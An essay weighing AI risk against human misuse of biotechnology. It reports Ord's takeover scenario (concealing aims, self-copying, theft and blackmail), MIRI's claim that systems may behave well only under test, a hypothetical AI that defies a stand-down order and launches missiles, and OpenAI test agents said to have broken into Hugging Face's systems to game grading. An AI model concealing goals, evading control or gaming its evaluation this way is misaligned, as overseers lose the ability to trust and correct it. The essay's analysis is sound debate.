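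Even an AI with a modest goal might be dangerous. Bostrom imagines a system whose only aim is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each recount makes success slightly more certain. But this assumes that the system loses nothing it values by recounting, and designers might be able to change that.

### Why people might be unable to correct the result

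Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, answered Musk and Hawking by asking whether people wouldn't notice such a system and turn it off. Ord replies that a system capable of foreseeing this would have reason to hide its aims until people could no longer resist. In one scenario he describes, the system then escapes human control by copying itself to thousands of computers, taking over many more, stealing money, and paying or blackmailing people to act for it. Human criminals have already done each of these things using the internet, so this part of the scenario requires no new science or robots.

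MIRI also argues that a system with no real chance of taking over may behave well whatever its goals are, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of what it would do with such a chance. Engineers normally learn from failures, but the first serious failure here could leave no chance to correct it. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible, but fear that humanity will not get the repeated attempts it would need.

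This step, however, requires a system to avoid detection when it is most vulnerable. The Spectator notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares expect a new superintelligence to need human help at first. While it does, people control its electricity, hardware and repairs, and can look for signs of trouble. Ord also admits that the final stage, from having the power of a criminal network to controlling the world, is more speculative than the earlier ones.

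Many critics accept that a sufficiently capable AI system would win a conflict with humanity. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us, but argues that the book leaves other premises undefended. *AI could defeat all of us combined* also separates whether AI systems could win from whether they would ever attack. A vivid account of how humanity would lose can make an attack seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

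### How AI differs from a pathogen

Even if all four steps hold, they show only that AI is dangerous. Those who argue that it is more dangerous than human misuse of biotechnology make four comparisons between the two.

Unlike a pathogen, a hostile AI could plan. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explains that he fears engineered pandemics far more than natural ones because somebody may be trying to cause mass death, whereas natural selection favours lethality only when it helps a germ spread. With a hostile AI, the planning would continue after release. A virus may evolve around a vaccine, but it cannot study the vaccination programme and work out how to disrupt it, as a hostile AI could. *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) likens the resulting conflict to a chess game between a modern program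 and a human. The contrast is less sharp if the people behind a biological attack are still at large, because they can adapt too, but they would be no cleverer than the people trying to stop them.

A sufficiently capable AI would also have every weapon open to a human attacker, including biological ones, and more. Ord imagines a system getting the people under its influence to use weapons of mass destruction, and MIRI expects a superintelligence to favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms because they work quickly. This helps show how much harm a hostile AI could do but not how likely one is, and while hostile people already exist, a hostile superintelligence does not. The two dangers also remain separate problems despite the overlap. In *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares calls AI-enabled bioterrorism a real issue but says that most measures against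 it would not stop superintelligence.

The third comparison concerns refuges. Robert Wiblin suggested to Ord that a disease would have difficulty reaching the last 1% of people, in remote places and nuclear submarines, while an AI would have a motive to spread. Ord agreed, at least "at some very high level". This gives a reason, missing from Altman's post, why a virus might leave survivors when a machine would not. But it assumes that the AI has a reason to look for survivors. Ord doubts this, and told Wiblin that he was not claiming AI was an extinction risk. A system might keep people alive because they are among the most interesting things it could study. Altman and MIRI think AI could kill everyone, so they and Ord all rank AI as the greater danger but disagree about what it would do.

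Ord's ranking depends more on permanence. Survivors of a pandemic might rebuild civilisation. Ord doubts very gloomy estimates of the chance of recovery because civilisation arose independently more than five times, although Wiblin pointed out that there has been only one industrial revolution. An AI that controlled the world would have reason to stop humans from regaining control, and it could keep backup copies of itself and protect its goals from change. Humans would then be in the position of orangutans, whose future depends on what another species decides. That could be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, though Ord allows that with luck the outcome might be decent. Human extinction caused by a pathogen would be just as permanent.

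### How firm Ord's ranking is

Ord put the chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century at about even, and the chance that they would then lose control of their future at one in five. Together these give his estimate of one in ten for AI. He thought anyone much more confident of keeping control would have to explain why, given how hard alignment researchers were finding the problem.

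Arden Koehler, Wiblin's co-interviewer, asked Ord whether he ranked AI first partly because it was the least precedented danger. Ord said the two were strongly connected. A long record of survival lets us conclude that a natural risk is low, but we have no such record with machines cleverer than people. Part of AI's lead over biotechnology in his ranking therefore comes from how little anyone knows about it. In the book he calls the case for AI risk the most speculative of the major risks he discusses, but argues that a speculative case for a large risk can matter more than a solid case for a tiny one.

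He also said that new evidence could easily move such an uncertain estimate, and that a figure of 2% for AI would not be very different from his own. He may be right when the question is whether to take AI seriously, but the difference changes the ranking of the two dangers. His estimate for engineered pandemics was one in thirty, or about 3.3%, so anyone who accepted that figure and put AI at 2% would rank biotechnology first.

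## The case that human misuse of biotechnology is the greater danger

Ord's figures would have to change only a little to put biotechnology first. The cosmologist Martin Rees, for many years Britain's Astronomer Royal, gives no figures but ranks it ahead of AI because he thinks the danger is closer. When Sergay asked him to rank the risks, Rees said the order depended on the time scale. In the short term he was "very worried about the misuse of bio" and of cyber techniques, while he thought a computer takeover was possible but "rather remote in the future".

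His view of AI is out of date, since the latest advances at the time of the interview were programs that had taught themselves to play Go and poker. This affects his ranking of the two threats but not his argument about biology.

### Bioerror and bioterror

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees used the word "bioerror" for an accident with a dangerous organism and "bioterror" for a deliberate attack. According to Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, both alarmed Rees more than self-reproducing nanomachines or superintelligent robots, and were closer to reality. Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of reaching the 22nd century. A New Statesman review of a later book wrongly gave that 50% as the chance of a biological disaster killing a million people by 2020. In Edge's *In the Matrix*, Rees explains that the nuclear threat alone could justify a 50% chance of a severe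 setback to civilisation, so his figure is not a separate estimate of the biological risk.

His argument starts from the fact that pathogens copy themselves. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection (2^20 is 1,048,576). An attacker who began with a thousand cases would reach the same number in about ten rounds. A thousandfold larger attack therefore only brings the result forward, and the eventual harm depends mostly on how well the disease spreads and how soon people stop it. The same arithmetic can help health authorities, who can end an outbreak without preventing every infection if they bring the average number of people each case infects below one. At an average of one half, one case leads to about two in total.

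Rees also expected many more people to acquire the necessary skills. The first draft of the human genome came from a $3 billion international project, and reading one person's genome now costs less than $1,000. In a passage quoted in *Wuhan wager* (Ridley, 2024), Rees predicted that by 2020 "thousands – even millions" of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. The number matters because even a very rare motive will turn up in a large enough group. If one capable person in a million wanted to start a pandemic, a group of a thousand would probably include no such person, but a group of a million would include one on average.

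Building a nuclear weapon requires large, specialised facilities that inspectors can look for. Biological work needs only small equipment, as Hawking also pointed out in 2001. Universities and drug companies use the same equipment for good purposes. Rees told Sergay that he could hardly imagine an inspection system that would catch every misuse. He expected governments to enforce global rules on biotechnology about as well as they enforce drug and tax laws.

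Rees also thought modern societies were more fragile than medieval ones. Survivors of the Black Death carried on fatalistically, but people today expect hospital treatment and depend on international supply chains. He feared that society might break down once patients overwhelmed the hospitals, perhaps with only 0.1% of the population ill. COVID-19 later overwhelmed hospitals in several countries without causing general breakdown, which suggests that he set the threshold too low. A much deadlier disease could still cause such a breakdown, especially if essential workers stayed at home.

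Pathogens, laboratories and people who want to kill already exist, whereas the four-step argument about AI begins with superhuman systems that nobody has yet built. This is the biggest advantage of the biological case, but it is stronger support for the risk of a serious pandemic than for the risk that civilisation ends. To end civilisation, a pathogen would probably have to be much worse than any that humanity has survived, and experts disagree about whether people could make one.

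### Jacobsen's "greatest overall threat"

The American journalist Annie Jacobsen brought the argument to a wide audience with *Biological War: A Scenario*, which Penguin Random House published in July 2026. The book begins with a fictional accident at a real Russian laboratory and ends with the collapse of society. In her summary, *Could a Single Pathogen Bring Down Civilization?*, Jacobsen calls biological weapons the "greatest overall threat" among weapons of mass destruction.

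Annie Jacobsen described an unclassified US Defense Department document in a PBS interview, *Annie Jacobsen and Geoff Bennett discuss Biological War on Settle In*. The document ranks nuclear weapons as the most destructive, with biological weapons close behind, but treats the biological threat as greater overall because biological weapons are easier to obtain. It does not compare either with AI. According to Vox's *The doomsday threat we’re ignoring*, Jacobsen wants biological war near the top of the list of threats, alongside AI, climate change and nuclear war. Her book supports giving biology more attention, but we can't cite it as ranking biology above AI.

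Jacobsen argues that the United States has no real defence against a large biological attack. She quotes Thomas Ehrhard, a retired air force colonel who ran war games for the Secretary of Defense, as saying that officials could only "mitigate extermination". She also describes "devolution", a classified programme to move selected officials into bunkers and keep a government running while most citizens die. The government's regular rehearsals of this programme are good evidence that officials take the possibility of such an attack seriously, but governments also rehearse for disasters they consider very unlikely.

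Her boldest claim, which she attributes to high-ranking officials, is that someone in a basement with very little knowledge of biology could make a biological weapon. A former Downing Street insider disagrees in a favourable review for the Spectator, *Will any lone fanatic soon be capable of bioterrorism?* (2026), writing that this still takes more skill and resources than a lone amateur has, although that margin of safety is shrinking. If the reviewer is right, Rees's prediction that there might be millions of capable people by 2020 was much too high.

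The reviewer also recalls a Downing Street meeting in 2020 at which experts dismissed the idea of a small group engineering a pathogen as science fiction, saying "You can't beat Darwin." The reviewer replied that researchers had already done much of what they called impossible. Part of the evidence comes from *gain-of-function* research, in which scientists give pathogens new abilities to study them. The US government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. This research shows that people can make some pathogens more dangerous, but a specialist laboratory's success doesn't establish what an amateur could do, or whether the result could bring down a civilisation.

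De Bretton-Gordon (2026), in *Apocalypse Now*, defends Jacobsen against the charge of alarmism by arguing that a worst case makes readers think about preparedness. That is a fair defence of a planning exercise, but to rank the two threats we would also need to know how likely the worst case is.

### The record of attacks and accidents

The table gives the main modern cases for which there are usable figures. It leaves out COVID-19 because its origin is disputed.

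| Event | Date | Type | Known or estimated human harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese programme in China | 1930s to 1945 | State experiments and attacks | Thousands of deaths at least; some estimates reach several hundred thousand |
| Outbreak at Aralsk, Soviet Union | 1971 | Probable weapons-test accident | 10 cases, 3 deaths |
| Birmingham laboratory escape, UK | 1978 | Research accident | 2 cases, 1 death |
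| Sverdlovsk leak, Soviet Union | 1979 | Weapons-plant accident | At least 66 deaths |
| Rajneeshee attack, United States | 1984 | Attack by a religious group | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological attempts, Japan | 1990 to 1995 | Attempted attacks by a cult | No known deaths |
| Anthrax letters, United States | 2001 | Attack through the post | 22 cases, 5 deaths |
| Beijing laboratory escape, China | 2004 | Research accident | 9 cases, 1 death |

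Japan's wartime biological weapons programme shows that a state with the intent and the resources can kill on a large scale. Its army experimented on prisoners and attacked Chinese towns. Williams reports that forecasters in the 2022 tournament usually counted these attacks when judging how often states kill at least a thousand people with biological weapons. For most other questions about such weapons, they found no past event that qualified. The attacks also reportedly infected many Japanese soldiers, and they did not cause a pandemic.

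Esvelt (2026), in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*, writes that the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of researchers and continued after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. Soviet planners accepted that using the weapons in war would probably harm their own population too. The programme's best-documented deaths came from accidents. The authorities concealed the Aralsk outbreak for decades and blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat. The Soviet signature and official denials were therefore poor evidence that no programme existed.

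Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill almost everyone and had money and trained scientists, but its biological efforts failed because it lacked the competence. Its nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo underground in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, far from a civilisation-scale disaster. The Rajneeshees had a much smaller aim, to influence a local election in Oregon by making voters ill.

The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, biodefence work gave one person the skill and access to carry out a biological attack. The attack killed five people but did not start an epidemic.

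Accidents have happened in civilian laboratories as well as in weapons programmes. In Birmingham in 1978, escaped smallpox virus killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer, after health workers had eliminated the disease in the wild. Foot-and-mouth virus that escaped in Britain in 2007 harmed livestock but not people. Jacobsen counts hundreds of accidents and containment failures worldwide over the decades, most of them far from catastrophic. The possible exception is an influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 after about twenty years. Many virologists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and one estimate puts the deaths at about 700,000, but nobody has established its source.

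A recent death in Siberia shows how hard it can be to tell whether an accident has happened. According to The Korea Times' *What do we know about plague institute lab worker's death in Russia?* (2026), a worker at a research institute in Irkutsk died of an unidentified pneumonia on 2 October, and the authorities quarantined about 200 contacts. Officials did not link the death to the worker's job and reported no relevant pathogens among the contacts. Days later Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from the severity of the response that there was a "nontrivial chance" of an engineered agent, but there was no public evidence of a laboratory accident.

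No known deliberate biological attack has killed 100,000 people since 1945, but this record is strong evidence only against yearly risks above 3.7%. At that yearly risk, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no such attack in 80 years. Even a yearly risk of 1% would mean a 63% chance of at least one attack over a century. Past rates may also overstate or understate future risk, because attackers' tools and defenders' medicine have both improved.

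### The bet with Steven Pinker

In 2002 Rees staked $1,000 on his prediction through Long Bets, a website for public wagers. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepted the bet in 2017, with a total stake of $400 and the winnings going to charity. *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, sets out the terms. Rees would win if a single biological attack or accident caused a million casualties within a six-month period that began before the end of 2020. He had spoken in 2003 of a million *fatalities*, but the detailed terms ideally also counted people who needed hospital treatment. They excluded deaths that the pathogen caused only indirectly.

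Pinker had written two books on long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease. He thought people treat pessimists as responsible and optimists as naive, which makes disaster seem more likely than it is. He also argued that any specific, extreme event that has never happened is unlikely, that few people want senseless destruction, and that even fewer have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees replied that gradual progress can make people overconfident, as in financial markets, where a sudden loss can wipe out years of small gains. Both accepted that pandemics have a "thick tail", meaning extreme ones are rare but not astronomically rare.

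Then COVID-19 caused far more than a million casualties. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Rees and Pinker discussed this by email in the first week of January 2021 and agreed at once to postpone settling the bet. Most experts then thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner, but neither man felt able to rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. By June, The Star's *The next global disaster is on its way, and we aren’t ready* (2021) had declared Rees the winner, while the two men wrote that the bet might never be settled.

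In December 2024 Ridley reported that one of them would pay at the end of the month. He expected Rees to pay, although he believed Rees deserved to win. He wrote the article before the payment, so it doesn't establish who paid.

Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. In June 2025 an advisory group to the World Health Organization judged that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but said it could not rule out a laboratory leak without information that China had not supplied. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden White House's response to the pandemic, said in August 2026 that he now thought a leak was the most likely explanation (Turley, 2026, *This is Going to Surprise Some People*). His change of mind is one person's judgement and adds no new evidence.

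*Bayesian Comparison of Covid Origins Hypotheses* (Weissman, 2026) estimates the odds that Covid had a research-related origin. It starts with prior odds and multiplies them by how much better that hypothesis predicts each observation than the alternative does. Using six observations, including the city of the first outbreak and the absence of a known animal host, Weissman finds that the odds strongly favour a research-related origin. He calls the estimate crude. If he had overstated the weight of each observation by a factor of two, the final odds would be 64 times too high, because the errors multiply.

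The origin matters far more to the argument than the $400 does. If one person had given Rees's event a 50% chance and another 5%, the evidence would favour the first person's view by ten to one if the event happened, but the second's by only 1.9 to one if it did not. A proven leak would therefore strengthen Rees's case about bioerror considerably, while a proven animal origin would weaken it only a little. Neither finding would be much evidence about the risk of bioterror.

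### A weapon that nobody can aim

Sceptics doubt that anyone with a rational purpose would use a weapon that spreads unpredictably. One forecaster in the 2022 tournament couldn't see why a state would choose biological weapons over bullets, poisons or nuclear weapons, which are "more easily aimed at the intended target". Others mentioned the cost of developing biological weapons and the lack of past successes. These reasons explain well why states have used them so rarely.

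Rees largely agrees. He expects governments, and terrorist groups with definite aims, to hold back from biological attacks because they cannot predict where an outbreak would spread. He fears a loner who thinks there are too many humans and doesn't care who dies, because that unpredictability would not deter such a person. Aum Shinrikyo shows that this motive exists, though very few groups have shared it.

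States don't always behave as the objection predicts, either. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still built a vast biological programme. Some forecasters thought that a state without nuclear weapons might want biological ones as a deterrent. A programme also creates danger before anyone decides to use its weapons, as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk showed. The strategic objection doesn't apply to bioerror, because accidents happen without a motive.

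The objection that terrorists have mostly failed is harder to answer. Pinker points out that lone geniuses rarely achieve great technical feats, and that mishaps, incompetence, defections and surveillance tend to ruin complicated plots. Milton Leitenberg, an American arms-control scholar, compares bioterrorism with ordinary causes of death in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*. Using figures from the 2000s, he attributes about 1.5 million American deaths a year to cancer, tobacco, obesity and hospital infections, whereas the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people.

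Rees replies that rare disasters are easy to miss in averages, and that even one successful attack is too many if the damage spreads around the world. He is right that a count of past deaths cannot rule out a much larger event. But the severity of a catastrophe does not make it likely, and his argument that one is likely depends on the skills needed to cause it continuing to spread. Those skills have spread more slowly than he predicted. How much AI will speed up their spread is a separate dispute.

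Many forecasters also expected better medicine to keep deaths down. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, and disease surveillance and public hygiene are better than in earlier centuries. Esvelt answers that these defences work against "blind evolution" but will fail against a competent attacker who can study and design around them. Such an attacker resembles the hostile AI of the previous section, which could also plan around its opponents. His reply is much less persuasive for accidents involving natural pathogens, or for attackers who struggle to make any weapon. Defenders can also slow the spread of many diseases without a new drug by reducing contact between people or cleaning the air they share.

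In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned about bacteria built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. They feared that such bacteria could escape the normal biological checks on infection and harm people, animals and plants on a vast scale. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells. The group concluded that nobody should create these organisms unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe, and asked funders not to support attempts to do so.

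The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Stopping the work early is therefore more practical than controlling equipment that laboratories everywhere already use. But one of the most extreme biological dangers then depends on an invention that doesn't yet exist, as does the case for AI as the greater threat.

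## The case that human choices are the danger, whatever the tool

Some people refuse to rank AI against biotechnology because they think the danger is people. On this view, a technology does serious harm only when somebody attacks with it, neglects its safety or rushes to use it before a rival does. Hawking came close to this view when he picked aggression as the human failing he would most like to correct. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to an IBM computer in 1997, was blunter, saying "Humans still have the monopoly on evil" in Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020). He fears dictators and terrorists, according to Khiri (2021), in *Chess legend Garry Kasparov warns humans a greater threat than AI*.

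Few would dispute that human choices are the danger in biotechnology, since a virus has no intentions and the comparison is already about human misuse, so the argument is mainly about AI. If the argument is right, much of what other people count as a danger from machines is a danger from the people who make and use them.

People who make this case often conflate three claims that could each be true without the others: that only people have bad intentions, that the remedy lies in institutions rather than technology, and that talk of rogue machines excuses the people who build them.

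### The replies to Hawking

Several writers answered Hawking after he told the BBC in December 2014 that full AI could end the human race. In *Stephen Hawking’s warning on end of the human race is wrong*, Ahlstrom called computers "inherently stupid" and pointed out that a chess program cannot do a calculator's job. He thought only the human mind could be creative.

Mark Bishop, professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths, University of London, thought Hawking was right to fear AI, but for the wrong reasons. In The Independent's *Stephen Hawking right about dangers of AI... but for the wrong reasons*, he says machines will never match the whole human mind, and that he worries instead about weapons that can attack without a human decision. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, Bishop (2014) argues that these weapons are dangerous because AI is unlike human intelligence,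 and that two badly designed systems facing each other could quickly escalate a tense situation into a catastrophe.

A New Statesman column from early 2015 argued that the danger lay with politicians. Its author saw almost no evidence outside science fiction for the robots Hawking feared, and thought a short conversation with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, would calm anyone's fears. The United States and Russia, however, were modernising their nuclear arsenals, and governments had done little about carbon dioxide after decades of warnings. The author traced both failures to an evolved suspicion that makes lasting international agreements hard to reach, and half-jokingly asked whether AI should run countries instead. But politicians who cannot agree about nuclear weapons or the climate will probably manage AI badly too, so the column's argument is also a reason to worry more about AI.

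In *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Bradley Love (2016) responds to increasingly widespread warnings about AI. He argues that for the foreseeable future machines will be a threat only when people direct them "by malice or through carelessness". His example of malice is Stuxnet, a computer virus that Western governments used against industrial infrastructure. He expects most of the harm from AI to be economic, and thinks the true danger is that people will not look after workers who lose their jobs to machines.

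Love uses "carelessness" broadly. He imagines an AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, and the AI mistakes the fallout and power cuts for a Soviet attack. The president orders it to stand down, but it takes his shaky voice as a sign of coercion and launches the missiles. Love blames human incompetence, but a machine that disobeys orders and can't be stopped is also a clear example of loss of control. If building such a machine counts as carelessness, Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with Love's statement and still believe everything they wrote about superintelligence.

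### What Bishop thought computers could never do

Bishop gave three reasons why computers would never reproduce the human mind. They lack understanding because, as the philosopher John Searle argued, a program can correctly answer questions about a Chinese story without understanding it. They lack consciousness because, if running a program could make a robot conscious, consciousness would have to be everywhere, even in a cup of tea. And they lack mathematical insight because, according to the physicist Roger Penrose, mathematicians reach some proofs in ways that no computation can copy.

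Penrose's claim about mathematics has held up worst, given the theorems AI systems have now proved. A defender could reply that his argument is about how people come to see that a proof is right, not whether a machine can produce one. Even so, his argument is no longer a reason to expect machines to fall behind people in mathematics.

Philosophers still dispute whether computers understand anything or could be conscious, and better performance doesn't settle either question. But neither question matters much to the danger. Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the program gives the right answers, and a military program that found winning strategies would still win without understanding them.

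Bishop's main argument against a runaway improvement in AI was what he called the "humanity gap". He said that because machines lack certain human abilities, a person working with an AI will always be more powerful than that AI alone. This may still be true of many kinds of work, but it is no longer true of chess, where the person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. Even a permanent gap would not rule out what Hawking feared, because an AI could overtake everyone working without one and go on improving, even if a person working with it could always beat it alone.

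Bishop's warning about weapons doesn't depend on any of this and has held up much better. *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* (Grossman, 2026) cites a press investigation into an American strike on an elementary school in Iran, which killed more than 100 children after the military relied too heavily on AI to choose targets. In that case people trusted a system that was worse than they thought, as Bishop had feared.

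### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest recent version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, and remained under human control. They present this as a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

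Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They expect capability to keep increasing, but for people to lose control, capable systems would also have to gain power. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody can prevent that, so they concentrate on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from becoming powerful. Organisations can give it access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs for when something goes wrong.

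They also expect ordinary caution to weed out dangerous systems. Suppose a company tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The company would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with an important decision. This is a good answer to stories about machines that take orders too literally, but it is weaker against a system that does well in tests and badly afterwards. The essay describes one such system, a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate when its developer tested it but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

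Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They are more concerned about inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power, which arise when people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests. They accept that terrorists will find AI somewhat useful for making biological weapons, but say this does not make bioterrorism an AI risk any more than terrorists' use of the internet makes it an internet risk. The same defences, such as restricting access to dangerous materials, would work whether or not attackers used AI. They therefore classify AI-assisted biological attacks as a biological risk, which is reasonable if AI adds little to what attackers can already do.

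The essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This is a large omission from an argument about human choices. It excludes the danger that Bishop thought most urgent, and armed forces that fear an enemy may be less cautious than Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to be.

### Harm without bad intentions

Kasparov may well be right that only people are evil, but this is not very reassuring, because neither the laboratory accidents of the last century nor the harm in Hawking's anthill example required malice. Kasparov's stronger point was that people set goals and machines only look for ways to reach them. He asked the creator of AlphaZero, a game-playing program, whether machines could set their own goals. The creator answered by talking about subgoals, and Kasparov replied that these were "not the same".

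The case for AI as the greater danger requires only that AI systems adopt harmful subgoals while pursuing the goals people give them. In 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find out how the test was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, say that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. People chose the test and the poor safeguards, but the agents came up with the break-in as a way to get a better score.

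In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) denies that this was a rogue AI. Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, thinks the idea of a rogue AI contradicts itself, because a truly general intelligence would stop and question an absurd order. He argues that today's language models cannot do this because they only extend a "plot" that their instructions began.

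Ord's reply to sceptics also answers the first part of this argument. He says a machine might see that nobody wanted the result and carry on anyway. If Archer is right about current models, they are more worrying than his title suggests, because they can break into a company's computers but cannot consider whether they should.

### Institutions and the technology they need

In The Observer's *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes* (2015), an AI expert at the University of Bath says it is wrong to think of AI as alien, and that the real question is whether people can keep regulating themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can, because they have done it before. Companies in mining, meatpacking and aviation once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. Among self-driving car developers, the cautious Waymo did well, while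 Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Their counterexample is social media, which regulators were slow to act on, partly because it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why safeguards inside an AI model cannot prevent all misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it will be used to sell shoes or steal passwords. They would therefore rely more on defences elsewhere, such as filters that catch fraudulent email, though these are also technology. After the Hugging Face break-in, they called for research into better methods of controlling AI agents, work to turn known methods into usable tools, and changes within companies so that people use them. They admitted that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. Institutions matter because somebody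 has to require safeguards, but they can require only those that engineers know how to build.

The right institutions also depend on the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor want powerful AI to be widely available, partly so that defenders can use it, and oppose most limits on access, though they concede that open release could make a superintelligence harder to control. But they favour restricting access to dangerous biological materials. Anyone deciding which technologies to restrict must compare what each can do, even if people are to blame for all the harm.

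### Whether talk of rogue machines excuses their builders

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that phrases such as "rogue agency" misdirect public concern and derail the law. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, adds that the story of rogue AI flatters its builders, who can present themselves as the only people able to keep humanity safe. Grossman considers visions of the apocalypse a useful distraction for anyone who opposes the ordinary methods of regulating technology. He also cites testimony from Israeli officers who felt morally absolved of killing civilians because a machine had chosen the target.

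The officers' testimony is good evidence that people use machines to avoid blame, but weak evidence that talk of *rogue* machines is the cause, since the software was doing the job its users had given it. A warning that a machine might escape control also need not excuse anyone. In many countries the keeper of a tiger is liable if it escapes and hurts somebody, even though nobody told it to attack. Kapoor and Narayanan want the law to make AI companies liable for their agents in a similar way. They also describe the public reaction to the 2026 incidents as "fierce", and credit the people who warn about AI safety with keeping up pressure on the companies. If such warnings generally excused the companies, they would probably reduce that pressure.

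Each side can question the other's motives. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay remains popular mainly because people want it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

### What a more powerful tool changes

In his 2018 column *The need for an intelligent debate about artificial intelligence*, the writer Kenan Malik points out that while governments panicked about high-tech terrorism, terrorists were driving cars into crowds. He writes that if a robot can blow itself up in front of a minister, so can a person, and that the problem is security.

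Those who fear biotechnology most can accept this history and still object that the tool matters. Suppose that ten people a year want to kill strangers. If each drives a car into a crowd and kills ten people, 100 die. If each tries to start a pandemic instead, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds and kills a million people, the average is 100,000 deaths a year. In this invented example, the malice is the same but the expected harm is a thousand times greater. The tool also matters when people are careless, because a spilled sample is far more dangerous if its contents can spread from person to person. This is why Rees worries about the spread of biological skills.

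Those who fear AI most object that people who start a system do not decide everything it does next. A pathogen also keeps spreading after the person who released it has changed their mind. Human choices matter most before the release, and afterwards much depends on whether anybody can still stop the process. If an AI resisted correction, its own actions would affect whether people could stop it.

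Narayanan accepts part of this. In a note from September 2026, he predicts that even when AI can do every well-defined task, people will still have to do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, which will give them chances to oversee the whole process. He calls this human bottleneck "a good thing". He writes that this could change if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop without people, and he thinks regulators should focus on that possibility. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) likewise defends the view of AI as a normal technology "unless and until" something like this happens. He doubts that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because he expects the remaining obstacles to be in the outside world.

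## How other public figures have framed the comparison

Few public figures who warn about AI or biotechnology state their conditions as carefully as Narayanan does. Most people know these figures' views from a single sentence or number. The table lists five of the best-known statements, each of which frames the danger differently.

| Speaker and date | Danger named | Compared with | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
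| Elon Musk, August 2014 | AI | Nuclear weapons | None given |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Human extinction from AI | Pandemics and nuclear war | None given |
| Bill Gates, January 2026 | Bioterrorism with AI's help | A natural pandemic | "Today" |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | AI killing all humans | Nothing | The next decade |
| Jensen Huang, September 2026 | The end of the world | Nothing | To 2030 |

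None of the five compares AI with human misuse of biotechnology, although people cite all of them in arguments about which is worse.

### The superlative and the list

In 2014 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". He must have meant what AI might become, since no AI system at the time could have destroyed a city, while states had thousands of weapons that could. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat". In March 2018, at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, he dropped "potentially" and called AI "far more dangerous than nukes".

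In these remarks, Musk compared AI only with nuclear weapons, and he did not say whether "dangerous" meant likelier or deadlier. The remarks therefore don't support ranking AI above an engineered pandemic, although a superlative like this leads listeners to put AI above every other threat.

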